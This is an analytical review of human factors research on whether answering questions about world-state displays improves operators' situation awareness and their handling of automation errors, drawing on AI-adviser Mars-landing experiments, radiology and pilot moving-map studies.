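# Does interacting with world-state information improve operators' situation awareness and their performance when automation errs?

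## What operators need to know, and what counts as interacting with a display

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a task, including what it means and where it is heading. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term mostly for operators, who supervise an automated system and answer for the outcome. Operators include pilots watching an autopilot and doctors weighing an AI system's advice. They usually look at displays to follow the world state, meaning the facts about the environment and the system that bear on the task. Looking may not be enough, so experimenters have had operators do something with the information, such as answer questions about it or mark it on a chart. They then test whether these operators know more than those who only watch, and cope better when the automation gets something wrong.

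For example, an operator might be following a search robot through a damaged building. Her screen shows a floor plan, which the robot fills in as it drives, with a small camera picture beside it and a battery reading below. A shelf has fallen across the east corridor, but it lies below the beam of the robot's laser scanner, so the robot marks the corridor as open on the floor plan. One end of the shelf is just visible through the dust in the camera picture. The robot's planned route out runs along that corridor.

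The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who published it in 1988 and a fuller theory in 1995. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research on people who work with AI systems, still starts from it. Endsley distinguishes three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, which for this operator means noticing the end of the shelf and reading the battery figure. Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean, in this case that the shelf blocks the corridor and so the floor plan is wrong. Level 3 is anticipating what comes next. The operator predicts that the robot will reach the shelf in about a minute, and that its battery may be flat by the time it has backed out and gone round the other way.

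An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. She may see the shelf but mistake it for a shadow, or realise that it blocks the corridor but not work out how much battery the detour will use. A display that helps her at one level may therefore do little to help her at the next.

She also needs to know about the automation itself. According to the National Academies, a person should be aware of the system's status, its likely performance and the validity of its underlying data. In this case, she needs to know that the scanner misses anything below its beam. If she keeps this in mind, she has a reason to check the camera picture before she approves a route.

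For teams of people and machines, researchers also use the term shared situation awareness, which means that the person and the machine agree about the facts both need. Some studies measure it as agreement on a judgment, so a team can score well even when both members are wrong, as when the operator trusts the floor plan and makes the same mistake about the corridor as the robot.

### Measuring what an operator knows

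The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the freeze probe. The experimenter pauses a simulated task without warning, blanks the display and asks about the situation, such as which corridors are open, how much battery is left and where the robot will be in a minute. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, describe one such method, SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), as one of the two main tools in the field. A freeze probe measures only what the operator can recall at that instant, so an operator who doesn't memorize the battery level because she knows exactly where to find it gets no credit for that knowledge. The method also requires a task that can be paused, and Smith (2025) points out in *Predicting Situation Awareness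 from Physiological Signals* that many real operations can't be.

An alternative is to ask the operator questions while the task runs and the display stays on, and to record how quickly and accurately she answers. This method does credit her for knowing where to look. But a slow answer is hard to interpret, because she may not have known the answer or may have been busy.

The second main tool that Kolb and colleagues name is the self-rating, in which operators fill in a questionnaire such as SART (the Situation Awareness Rating Technique) after the task. It is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task. But people can't report what they don't know they missed, so the operator who believed the floor plan, and had no reason to doubt it, might rate her own awareness highly.

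That leaves inference from behaviour or from the body, such as where people look or how their heart rate changes. Kolb and colleagues worked out a version for a household robot. The robot keeps its own map of the objects in the house. Whenever a person comes into its camera's view, the software takes the person's position and the direction their torso faces, works out which of the mapped objects they could see, and copies those into a second map that stands for the person's beliefs. Between sightings it assumes a plausible path. To compare any two maps *A* and *B*, the researchers defined a distance:

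SMCC(*A*, *B*) = Σ minCost(*A*ᶜ, *B*ᶜ), summed over all classes of object *c*

Here *A*ᶜ and *B*ᶜ are the objects of one class, such as spoons, in each map, and minCost is the shortest total distance the objects in the first set would have to move to match the second. Dividing by the number of objects gives the average misplacement in metres. The researchers can use this measure to score the person's beliefs against the true state of the house, the robot's map against the true state, and the software's guess about the person's beliefs against what the person actually believes.

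The same separation helps with the damaged building, where the building itself, the robot's map of it and the operator's beliefs can all differ. The danger is that the operator will believe the map where it is wrong. As a measure of awareness, however, the method covers only level 1, and it assumes that people notice every object in view. It also estimates the person's beliefs from the robot's own map, so a robot that had missed the shelf could not record that the operator had seen it.

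Probes also complicate comparisons of watching with answering, because operators have to respond to them. If an experimenter asks three times in half an hour which corridors are open, the operator learns that corridors matter and starts to keep track of them. Using probes to score a group that is only supposed to watch therefore gives that group some of the treatment, which could hide a real difference between the groups. Asking varied questions at unpredictable times reduces the problem, and adding a group that receives no probes until the end lets the experimenter check for it.

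### From no information to control

"Involvement" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating them as the same. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with help from an AI adviser. Three groups differed in what they did with information about the world state. One group got none. An "observation-only" group looked at screens showing satellites, weather and the entry angle. An "interactive" group saw the same screens and had to answer a multiple-choice question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. The questions were meant to make people "actively process each information source to a minimum degree". The study did not include control, which would be a fourth level of involvement.

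| Rung | What the operator does | In the damaged building |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Receives only the automation's output | Reads "route found" and approves it or refuses |
| Observation | Looks at the world state and need not respond | Watches the floor plan and the camera picture |
| Interaction | Has to answer, request, mark or correct, without steering the system | Labels each corridor open or blocked after checking the picture |
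| Control | Makes the decisions or carries out the actions that steer the system | Chooses the route or drives the robot |

Operators who observe world-state information have facts that operators without it lack. If they judge better as a result, that is useful for designing a display, but it doesn't show that answering questions about the information works better than looking at it. Operators who interact with the information have the same facts as those who observe it, but must also answer questions about it. An experiment that compares an interactive group with a group that had no information therefore changes both the facts available and the demand on operators, so its result can't be attributed to either change alone.

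An operator who controls a robot also knows where it is heading because she has just sent it there, and each movement gives her feedback on what she did. Without that control, the out-of-the-loop problem may appear, in which people have difficulty noticing and handling a failure after automation has done the work for them. Endsley and Esin Kiris's 1995 experiment on this problem varied how much of each decision people made themselves, so it concerns control, the highest level of interaction. Its results may or may not carry over to an operator who answers questions about a system she doesn't steer.

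Whether a response counts as interaction or control depends on what the system does with it. Suppose an operator marks the east corridor as blocked. If the system only logs the mark, she has interacted with the display. If the robot plans a new route around every corridor she marks, she is also controlling the robot, and any benefit could come from the better route rather than from what she learned by clicking.

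### A hypothesis with two links

The case for interactive displays is a chain. Interaction raises situation awareness, and higher situation awareness improves performance when the automation errs.

Interaction may fail to improve awareness, or it may improve awareness without improving performance. An operator may label every corridor correctly and still approve the robot's wrong route because she assumes the robot has better information than she does. This is overreliance, following the automation when it is wrong. Or she may know exactly what is about to happen but have no time to stop it. Bakdash et al. (2021) pooled studies and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between measures of awareness and performance, which suggests that the two are weakly related. Interaction could also improve performance without improving awareness, if the extra step merely slows down a hasty approval.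 An experiment therefore has to measure both what operators know and how they perform.

When awareness is measured also matters, because errors can raise it. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), a study of drivers in partly self-driving cars, found higher awareness in drives where the automation failed than in drives without errors. During failures, the drivers turned from their secondary task to the road and scanned more of it. If an experimenter measures awareness only after the robot has hit the shelf, a high score may be a result of the collision, so it is weak evidence that the operator could have prevented it.

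### Why answering might beat looking

The best-known psychological reason to expect the first link to hold is the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) established this with word pairs on cards. In the "read" condition, a card showed both words, such as *rapid–fast*. In the "generate" condition, it showed *rapid–f*, and the student, who had been told the words were synonyms, had to produce *fast*. Both groups said both words aloud, so they spoke the same amount. On a later recognition test, students who had generated the words recognized more of them and were more confident in their answers.

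The effect held across five experiments, with rhymes as well as synonyms, at a fixed pace and at the students' own pace. It made no difference whether students knew that a test was coming, which is encouraging for operators, whose job is not to memorise their screens. The gain is moderate. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, a paper on when difficulty helps learning, cites an average of 0.40 standard deviations across 86 studies. In one experiment in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, which used pupil size to track effort, people remembered 59 percent of the words they had generated and 51 percent of those they had read.

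The student with *rapid–f* had to retrieve a word from memory, but an operator who answers "which corridor is blocked?" with the display in front of her can look the answer up. Her gain may come more from attention than from retrieval, because the question makes her look at something she would have skipped. When Gardiner and Hampton added a task meant to make people process each item more fully, the advantage of generating over reading shrank greatly or disappeared, which suggests that attention also explains a good part of the advantage in the laboratory. If that carries over to displays, a designer has some freedom, because any response that requires a proper look at the item might work.

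Self-testing is a third possible mechanism, which psychologists distinguish from generation. Studies of the testing effect compare people who study material and then test themselves on it with people who study it twice. For an operator, a question works as a test only if the screen is blanked, because she then has to retrieve what she saw earlier. The same question may therefore have a different effect when the screen is on.

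### Reasons for doubt

The generation effect may be too narrow to help much. In their third experiment, Slamecka and Graf used rhyming pairs such as *save–cave* and tested memory for the cue as well as for the generated word. Students recognised words they had generated far better than words they had read, but generating didn't improve their recognition of the cues, even though they had to read each cue to find the rhyme. A fifth experiment, which tested recall, was less clear. Students recalled 68 percent of the second words after generating them and 61 percent after reading them, while their recall of the cues was 53 percent after generating and 51 percent after reading. The difference between those two gains wasn't statistically reliable, and Slamecka and Graf left the matter open.

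This could be a serious limitation for an operator. A question about the battery may help her remember the battery figure but not the shelf in the next panel. It may also draw her eyes to the battery during the few seconds when the shelf is in view. Whoever writes the questions has to guess which facts will matter, and automation errors tend to involve things nobody anticipated. Understanding and anticipation also depend on relating facts, which separate questions may not encourage.

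Remembering information is also different from being up to date. Students in these experiments learned lists that didn't change, but the status of a corridor can change. An operator who firmly remembers having marked a corridor as open ten minutes ago may be slower to notice that it no longer is. I know of no reason to think the memory experiments settle whether this happens.

Interacting with a display also adds to workload, the mental effort a task demands. Every response takes time away from watching, and an operator with several robots may not have that time. Srivastava and colleagues found that participants reported more effort when they had world-state information than when they had none, so even the lower levels of interaction take effort.

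People learn to answer prompts by rote. If an operator has to press "confirmed" at every junction, and the floor plan has been right forty times, she will probably press it the forty-first time without looking. Questions with a checkable answer offer some protection because wrong answers can be detected, but not much if the same answer is nearly always correct.

### Which errors awareness can expose

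Even an operator who knows the display perfectly can catch only errors that produce visible signs. The term "automation error" covers several kinds of events, and the signs they produce differ greatly.

World-state information has the best chance of helping when the advice is wrong but the facts behind it are correct. In Srivastava and colleagues' second experiment, the adviser's assessment of the state of the world was always correct, but its recommendations to land or abort failed under a particular weather condition, and participants didn't know this. Only those who saw the weather could compare it with the advice and, over several trials, perhaps work out when to distrust the adviser.

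A wrong report of the world is harder to catch, because the error is in the facts themselves. The operator in the damaged building might notice it only because the camera doesn't depend on the scanner. Without the camera, she would have only the floor plan, and labeling each corridor would make her copy the robot's mistake. If the generation effect applies, she would also remember the mistake better for having produced the labels herself. Kolb and colleagues note that a robot with an inaccurate map may misinform the people it helps. The National Academies add that an adversary could corrupt the data that both the operator and the AI system rely on.

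*Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) models display design mathematically, treating the choice of what to show as a choice of sensors. It measures a display by the dimension of the part of the system's state that the operator can reconstruct and predict from it. That part can include more than the screen shows, since an operator can, for example, work out speed from a series of positions. But an error wholly outside that part changes nothing the operator can see, so interacting with the display will not reveal it.

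When the action is wrong, the map and the plan are both correct, but the robot turns left where the plan has it turning right. Operators can see this error in the robot's movement only if they know the plan, so awareness of the automation matters here as much as awareness of the building.

A breakdown is often obvious because the robot stops moving or the adviser stops giving advice. Awareness can still help the operator take over well, since an operator who already knows where the shelf is and how much battery remains can start driving at once.

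The National Academies describe operations "on the loop", where the automation works so fast, or on so much data, that nobody expects a person to step in before an error happens. At most, an operator can use her awareness to decide when to switch the system off or change how it behaves after the first error.

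## The Mars landing experiments: no information, looking, or answering questions

Researchers at Georgia Tech ran the most direct test of whether answering questions about world-state information helps operators more than just looking at it. They ran the Mars landing task twice, once with an adviser that was always right and once with one that was often wrong. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh reported the first experiment in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022). Their 2023 preprint added the second, and a journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, followed in 2024.

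Srivastava and colleagues started from the OODA loop, a model of decision-making whose steps are observe, orient, decide and act. With most AI advisers, the software gathers and interprets the facts, and the person is involved only from the decision onward. The researchers suspected that this is why people follow bad advice, so they tried to involve people in the first two steps by showing them the facts behind the advice, without explaining how the adviser worked.

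### One landing, step by step

The participant commands a spacecraft in orbit around Mars. In the fullest version of the task, she first views the three world-state screens, which cover satellites, weather and entry angle, and answers a question about each. She then judges whether conditions are risky or safe enough to attempt a landing, and learns whether the adviser, called the AI Mission Computer, agrees.

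Next she sees a proposed flight path, shown in six charts. They plot velocity against altitude; heating rate, heat load and acceleration over time; the path in latitude and longitude; and confidence in the landing. Shading separates safe, risky and dangerous values. She marks each chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe" and decides whether to execute the landing or abort. The adviser's verdict on the landing appears only after she has decided. She can then keep or change her decision, and she has no time limit.

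The adviser contained no AI. The researchers scripted its answers in advance, so everyone who met a given scenario received the same advice.

Srivastava and colleagues varied the world-state information participants received and how they used the charts. There were no-information, observation and interaction conditions, and participants in the no-information condition began with the flight path. Half the participants marked the charts and half only looked at them, which made six groups in total.

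Each experiment had 90 participants, who were recruited online and had no experience of the task. The first experiment had six groups of 15, according to slides by Srivastava and Feigh (2022), also titled *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Participants watched training videos and flew six practice landings. Those who met a required standard then flew ten landings that counted. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) adds that during practice, but not during the ten landings, participants learned whether their decisions were right. Participants in the second experiment were not told when the adviser began to fail.

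### When the adviser was always right

In the first experiment, participants without world-state information made the same decision as the adviser on 60 to 85 percent of landings before they saw its verdict. With the information, the range was 80 to 95 percent. Because the adviser was always right, these figures are also the percentages of participants' first decisions that were correct.

The researchers tested the difference with an *F* statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The *p* value is the probability of an *F* at least as large as the one observed if the condition made no difference. For the world-state condition, *F* was 10.425 and *p* was 0.0001. By the usual conversion, the condition explains about a fifth of the variation in first decisions not explained by the other factors, which is a large effect for a few screens of information.

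The advantage disappeared once people saw the adviser's verdict. All three conditions ended at about 90 percent agreement (*F* = 0.076, *p* = 0.9265), because people without the information changed their minds more often to match the adviser. In the conference paper, Srivastava and colleagues called this overreliance. I don't think the first experiment can show overreliance, because the adviser was never wrong. Every change of mind toward the adviser corrected a wrong decision, and people who had disagreed more often at the start had more decisions to correct. In the later preprint, the researchers accept that the behavior "may be seen as positive" in this case.

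So the information helped people judge better on their own, but it made no measurable difference to the average outcome, because a reliable adviser supplied whatever they had missed.

### When the adviser was wrong four times in ten

The second experiment is the one relevant to automation errors. The adviser's landing verdict was now right in only 60 percent of scenarios, because of its hidden weakness in one kind of weather. The researchers chose 60 percent because earlier work had estimated that unreliable automation starts to affect people at about 70 percent reliability.

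Before seeing the verdict, participants without world-state information agreed with the adviser on 60 to 75 percent of landings, and those with it on 55 to 70 percent. Neither this difference nor the difference in final agreement across all ten landings was statistically significant. But when Srivastava and colleagues analyzed only the landings on which the adviser was wrong, they found that final agreement depended strongly on the world-state condition, falling toward 40 percent as participants got more involved with the information. When the adviser was right, agreement rose toward 100 percent.

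| Outcome | World-state condition | Marking the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser always right: initial agreement | *F* = 10.425, *p* = 0.0001 | *F* = 2.960, *p* = 0.0891 |
| Adviser always right: final agreement | *F* = 0.076, *p* = 0.9265 | *F* = 1.844, *p* = 0.1782 |
| Adviser always right: changes of mind toward the adviser | *F* = 18.95, *p* < 0.0001 | *F* = 0.408, *p* = 0.5244 |
| Adviser 60% right: initial agreement | *F* = 1.577, *p* = 0.2127 | *F* = 2.465, *p* = 0.1203 |
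| Adviser 60% right: final agreement, all landings | *F* = 2.597, *p* = 0.0806 | *F* = 0.937, *p* = 0.3358 |
| Adviser 60% right: final agreement when it was wrong | *F* = 8.115, *p* = 0.0006 | *F* = 2.471, *p* = 0.1198 |

I'm not very worried that this significant result comes from a subset of trials, after a null result in the whole set. That pattern is often a warning sign, because researchers can keep dividing their data until something turns up. But landings with wrong advice are the obvious place to look for protection against wrong advice, and a *p* value of 0.0006 would still be significant after a correction for about eighty tests.

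The protection was only partial, since each participant received four wrong recommendations in ten landings and a person who agreed with 40 percent of them still accepted one or two. The errors were also relatively easy to catch. Srivastava and colleagues designed them so that novices could detect them, and an adviser that fails four times in ten gives people many chances to become suspicious, whereas operators of real systems may go months without seeing a failure.

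### Why agreement is a poor score

Srivastava and colleagues treat 60 percent as the ideal rate of agreement with an adviser that is right 60 percent of the time. An operator who accepts all the good advice and rejects all the bad will agree at that rate, but so will many operators who judge the advice much less accurately.

Suppose an operator agrees with the adviser at rate *a* when it is right and at rate *b* when it is wrong. The only options are to land or abort, so an operator who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. Therefore:

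agreement = 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*

score = 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *b*)

If agreement is exactly 60 percent, then 0.6*a* = 0.6 − 0.4*b*. Putting that into the second equation gives:

score = 1 − 0.8*b*

The rate *b* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the score can be anything from 100 percent down to 20 percent. Over ten landings, six with right advice and four with wrong, the possibilities look like this:

| Right advice accepted (of 6) | Wrong advice accepted (of 4) | Agreement | Score |
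|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 60% | 20% |

An operator who ignored the screens and agreed with the adviser at random on 60 percent of landings would also match the supposed ideal agreement rate, and would score 52 percent on average. Following the adviser every time would raise her score to 60 percent, with 100 percent agreement.

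By the same arithmetic, information could help a good deal while overall agreement hardly changed. In an invented example, an operator without information accepts 85 percent of right advice and 55 percent of wrong advice. With information, she accepts 93 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice. Her agreement slips from 73 to 72 percent, because the two changes nearly cancel, but her score rises from 69 to 80 percent. I chose these rates to roughly match the scores of about 70 and 80 percent that Srivastava and Feigh later reported for this task. The nonsignificant results for overall agreement in the second experiment are therefore weak evidence that the information didn't help.

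*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, raises the same objection more generally. Agreement with an AI system doesn't show when users were right or how its advice influenced them. The paper distinguishes overreliance from underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice, but a single agreement rate mixes the two.

### Did answering beat looking?

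The strong result for wrong advice shows that the world-state condition mattered, but not which of the three conditions (no information, observation and interaction) differed from each other. The test treats them as levels of a single factor, which can be significant because of any difference among them.

The preprint does not compare observation with interaction directly, and the *F* for all three conditions cannot show whether answering questions adds anything to looking. For example, if the average scores were 73, 88 and 88 percent, answering would add nothing, whereas if they were 74.3, 83 and 91.7 percent, it would add as much again as looking does. Both sets of averages produce the same *F* when the groups are equal in size and have the same spread within them. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* attributes the benefits in its abstract to providing relevant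 information, and does not claim there that answering questions about the information works better than viewing it.

Srivastava and colleagues say that agreement with wrong advice fell "as the participant's world state awareness increased", which suggests that the interaction group did best. But Srivastava and Feigh's slides on the first experiment label two differences in initial agreement as highly significant and a third as not significant. This could mean that both information groups did better than the no-information group and didn't differ from each other, though the third label may refer to marking the charts, which also had no significant effect.

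The published statistics for the first experiment don't support another finding in the slides, that interacting with either the world state or the charts improved performance, while interacting with both weakened it. This finding would matter to designers because it would mean that a second round of questions can undo the benefit of the first. If doing both were harmful, the effect of the world-state questions should depend on whether people also marked the charts. The test for that dependence gave *F* = 0.650 and *p* = 0.5248 for initial agreement, and *F* = 0.030 and *p* = 0.9706 for final agreement.

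Even a direct comparison would probably have missed a moderate benefit. Each experiment had about 30 people in the observation condition and 30 in the interaction condition. If answering questions helped by 0.40 standard deviations, the average size of the generation effect in memory research, a standard test on groups that small would detect the benefit only about one time in three. Detecting it reliably would take about 100 people in each condition.

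The observation group also had to judge whether conditions were risky or safe, and its members then compared their judgment with the adviser's. This counts as interaction in the sense used here because it is a required response to displayed information. The experiment therefore compared one question per landing with four. If most of the benefit comes from having to form any judgment at all, both groups received it, and the three extra questions could add little. A group that saw the screens and went straight on to the flight path would have been a better test of the effect of looking alone.

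The charts offer a cleaner comparison because everyone saw all six, and the only difference was that half the participants had to mark them. Marking had no significant effect on any outcome in the table above, and the trends were inconsistent. With the perfect adviser, people who marked the charts agreed with it somewhat less in their first decisions, so they were wrong more often. With the imperfect adviser, they came somewhat closer to 60 percent agreement, and Srivastava and colleagues describe their final performance as better. With 45 people in each group, a test would miss a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations about half the time, so marking could still have a useful effect that this comparison didn't detect.

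### What the participants knew

Srivastava and colleagues interpret the results as an improvement in situation awareness, specifically shared situation awareness, which they measured as agreement between the participant's judgment and the adviser's. They call this a "crude measure" and concede that they couldn't verify the improvement, because they had no way to measure the awareness of people who neither saw the world state nor marked the charts. They collected answers to the world-state questions only from the interaction group, and no participant took a freeze probe.

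Agreement is also a weaker standard than the term usually implies for a team. The National Academies use Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, under which each member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. If an adviser recommends aborting, a commander who aborts because she has understood the dust storm and one who aborts because a chart has a lot of red on it both agree with the adviser, but only the first meets this definition.

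The researchers also conclude that participants discovered the adviser's "error boundary", the conditions under which it fails. They inferred this from the drop in agreement with wrong advice. But participants could have rejected that advice without learning anything about the adviser. Its failures coincided with a particular kind of weather, which the information groups could see. Someone following the rule "don't land in a dust storm" would reject the bad advice and might never notice that the adviser's errors were systematic. To test whether people had learned the boundary, the researchers could have asked them to predict, from the weather alone, whether the next recommendation would be right.

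The information groups also had a more direct clue. Before they saw the flight path, they learned the adviser's judgment of the world state, which was always correct. Srivastava and colleagues describe the adviser's errors as all "risky". If that means it recommended landing in dangerous conditions, participants in these groups had just learned that the adviser itself rated the conditions as risky, and they could catch the error by noticing that its recommendation contradicted that rating. The no-information group received only the recommendation and had nothing to compare it with.

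So the information groups had three advantages: the facts, a prompt to judge them, and the adviser's correct assessment of the risk. Any of these could have produced the benefit. Withholding the adviser's assessment of the world state would remove the third. Making that assessment sometimes wrong would be a harder and, I think, more useful test, because real sensors and maps fail too. None of the Mars experiments tested that kind of error.

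### Effort, frustration and trust

After the ten landings, participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In the first experiment, people with world-state information reported more effort but less frustration, and rated their own performance higher. In the second, they again reported more effort (*F* = 3.5694), along with more mental demand (*F* = 6.5426), but differences in frustration (*F* = 0.7146) and perceived performance (*F* = 0.5273) were no larger than expected by chance. Srivastava and colleagues write that the information raised participants' confidence in both experiments, but their statistics for the second don't support this.

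In both experiments, people who marked the charts tended to report more mental demand and frustration. They also felt less successful with the perfect adviser, but still rated their success highly with the imperfect one.

The display had little effect on trust. Participants rated their trust in the adviser's capabilities on a scale from −3 to 3. In the first experiment, the world-state condition made no difference. In the second, trust fell as people received more information, but the decline could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.4764). The preprint's abstract says that the technique "accurately calibrated" trust, and I don't see how a nonsignificant trend supports that. People with the information did reject more of the bad advice while reporting roughly the same trust in its source, which is a reason to be careful with studies that use trust ratings instead of measuring reliance.

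### Other displays and one-sentence explanations

The Georgia Tech group used the same task in two further experiments. In the first, Srivastava, Jack Kolb and Feigh varied how abstractly the screens presented the world state, from condensed to overwhelmingly detailed. According to Srivastava and Feigh, task performance, shared situation awareness and trust were maintained across the levels of abstraction. This makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on the particular screens chosen. It also suggests that, in this task, having the relevant facts matters more than how they are presented, although finding no differences between formats doesn't prove that they work equally well.

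The last experiment in the series compared world-state information, which Srivastava and Feigh call context, with explanations of the advice. The four conditions were context only, explanation only, both, and neither. The adviser was again right 60 percent of the time. The explanation was one sentence, shown with the adviser's verdict, that cited two or three of the charts. One example in the paper describes the heating as risky and the acceleration and landing figures as particularly bad.

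The analysis covered 180 participants, but the data for the "neither" and "context only" conditions came from the earlier experiments. The researchers were therefore comparing people recruited on different occasions, and any difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of the display.

Participants who had neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision on about 70 percent of landings. With context, an explanation or both, the figure was about 80 percent (*F* = 8.787, *p* < 0.0001). Participants in each of these three conditions did better than those who had neither, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another. People who always followed the adviser would have scored 60 percent, so even those who saw only the charts caught some of its errors.

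People who received only an explanation, which pointed them to the right charts, never saw the satellites or the weather, but they did about as well as those who had. Better decisions in this task therefore don't require world-state information, which weakens the argument that better performance shows better situation awareness.

The explanations were unusually helpful, though, because when the adviser was wrong, they cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its recommendation. An operator who read "execute" next to evidence for aborting had good reason to stop. A real system might instead select evidence that makes its mistake look sensible. I expect context would have an advantage over such explanations, because the weather screen looks the same whatever the adviser recommends, but this experiment can't confirm that.

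There was some sign of such an advantage in how often people changed their decisions to match the adviser. Those who received only an explanation did so slightly more often than those who had context. Srivastava and Feigh report *F* = 3.469 and *p* < 0.0001 for the difference among the four conditions, but these two numbers are inconsistent. With samples of this size, an *F* of 3.469 corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.02, so the effect is probably real but much less certain than the reported *p* value indicates.

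The results for interaction also contain a discrepancy. Half the participants again marked the six charts, and Srivastava and Feigh write that only the form of help significantly affected the correctness of final decisions. But their table lists *F* = 6.199 and *p* = 0.0137 for marking the charts, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. They don't state the direction of the effect. It was probably positive, since people who marked the charts did somewhat better in the earlier experiment with the imperfect adviser, which supplied part of these data.

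If so, this is the best evidence in the whole series that interacting with information beats looking at it, and the researchers passed over it. The larger sample may explain why the benefit appeared here, since 180 people give a much better chance of detecting a moderate benefit than 90 do. I would still treat the result as tentative, because it is one of nine tests in the paper's three main tables and wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The charts also describe the adviser's proposed flight path, so even a solid result would be about interacting with a proposal, and the questions about satellites and weather might work differently.

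Marking also took time. Srivastava and Feigh found that marking, rather than reading the context or the explanation, accounted for most of the extra time people spent on a landing. They report an average of roughly three seconds per landing for people with neither kind of help, which is hard to believe for a task with six charts and two decisions, and may be a mistake in the units. If it is correct, those participants can hardly have read the charts, and marking may have helped just by making people look at them. Nobody was under time pressure in these experiments, so the extra time did not hurt them, but a pilot or a controller might have to take that time from other tasks.

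### Later work and a warning from radiology

No direct replication of the Mars experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Feigh's group has moved on to related questions. Narayanan and Feigh studied whether having a mental model of their AI teammates helps people work better with them, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025). Parakh and Feigh studied how people assign responsibility among several AI agents when a decision's results arrive late, in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Neither paper compares looking at the world state with answering questions about it.

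All the participants in the Mars experiments were also novices with a few minutes of training. Professionals already know which facts matter, so they may gain less from being led through the information, or they may make better use of it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots on diverting a flight, comparing recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots throughout the decision instead of giving them an answer. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system. They also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, whereas the Mars novices took longer when they had more information.

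Results from radiology are less encouraging. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without AI predictions. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in cases where it was most valuable. When the AI's predictions appeared alongside the history, that relationship reversed, and the radiologists made worse use of the history even though it was on the screen.

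Two differences between the tasks might explain the conflict. Participants on the Mars task studied the context and committed to a decision before they saw the adviser's verdict, while the radiologists saw the history and the AI's predictions together. The radiologists' context was also information that the AI didn't have, whereas the Mars screens showed the facts on which the adviser supposedly based its advice. Nobody has run the Mars task with the verdict shown from the start, so it is unclear how much of the protection against wrong advice would remain.

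## Pilots and pedestrians with moving maps

In the Mars experiments, the researchers had to infer what participants knew from their decisions. Navigation researchers can measure knowledge and performance separately, because a traveler can reach a destination by following a line on a screen and learn almost nothing about the places along it. They measure how well people travel with an aid, then take the aid away and ask them to cover the same ground again to measure what they know of their surroundings.

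The aid is usually a moving map, an electronic map that marks the traveler's current position, often using GPS. Pilots who fly under visual flight rules, in weather clear enough to steer by sight, can instead navigate by pilotage, which means matching rivers, roads and towns outside the window to a paper chart. With a moving map, they don't have to do this matching.

### Pilots as tour guides

The best-known tests with pilots come from NASA's Ames Research Center. *The Effects of GPS and Moving Map Displays on Pilot Navigational Awareness* (Casner, 2007) summarizes two experiments on cross-country flights. In the first, two groups of pilots flew a circuit of checkpoints, one with only a paper chart and the other with the same chart plus a GPS computer and a moving map. Both groups then had to fly the circuit again without any navigational help.

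The pilots who had used only the chart found the checkpoints again with reasonable accuracy. Of the pilots who had used the moving map, half also did so, a quarter made larger errors in identifying the checkpoints, and a quarter could not find their way back to the airport they had left. These round fractions suggest that the group was small, so they are only a rough guide to how often pilots in general would get lost.

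Casner also found that the pilots' measured awareness differed markedly from what they believed it to be. This could happen because a pilot with the map on can answer any question about her position by glancing at it, so she never discovers how little she would know without it. Self-rating questionnaires are therefore a poor way to judge these displays, and the pilots who most need to pay more attention to the ground may see no reason to.

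Like a freeze probe, the second flight tested what pilots knew about their position without counting whether they knew where to look it up. This would understate the map's usefulness if the map never failed, but what pilots know without the map is the relevant measure for studying automation errors.

The first experiment provides little evidence about interaction itself. Pilots with only a chart had to work out where they were and where to turn, so they controlled the navigation, while pilots with the moving map could leave much of it to the computer. The comparison is therefore closer to one between control and monitoring, and Casner describes the difference between the groups as an out-of-the-loop effect.

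The second experiment compares interaction with observation more directly. A different set of pilots flew the same checkpoints with the GPS and moving map. The only addition was that they had to act as tour guides, pointing out geographical features to a passenger. They too were then unexpectedly asked to fly the circuit with the GPS and map switched off. This time the pilots did about as well as those who had navigated by chart, a significant improvement in measured awareness.

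This is stronger evidence for interaction than anything in the Mars series, but it has weaknesses. The tour guides were different people from the pilots in the first experiment. If the comparison was between the two experiments, as the published description suggests, some of the improvement could reflect who took part or the conditions on the day. The test also favored the tour guides, because by pointing out landmarks such as a reservoir and a racetrack beside the route, they had rehearsed the cues they needed to fly it again. The result doesn't show that they would also have known more about their fuel or the weather ahead.

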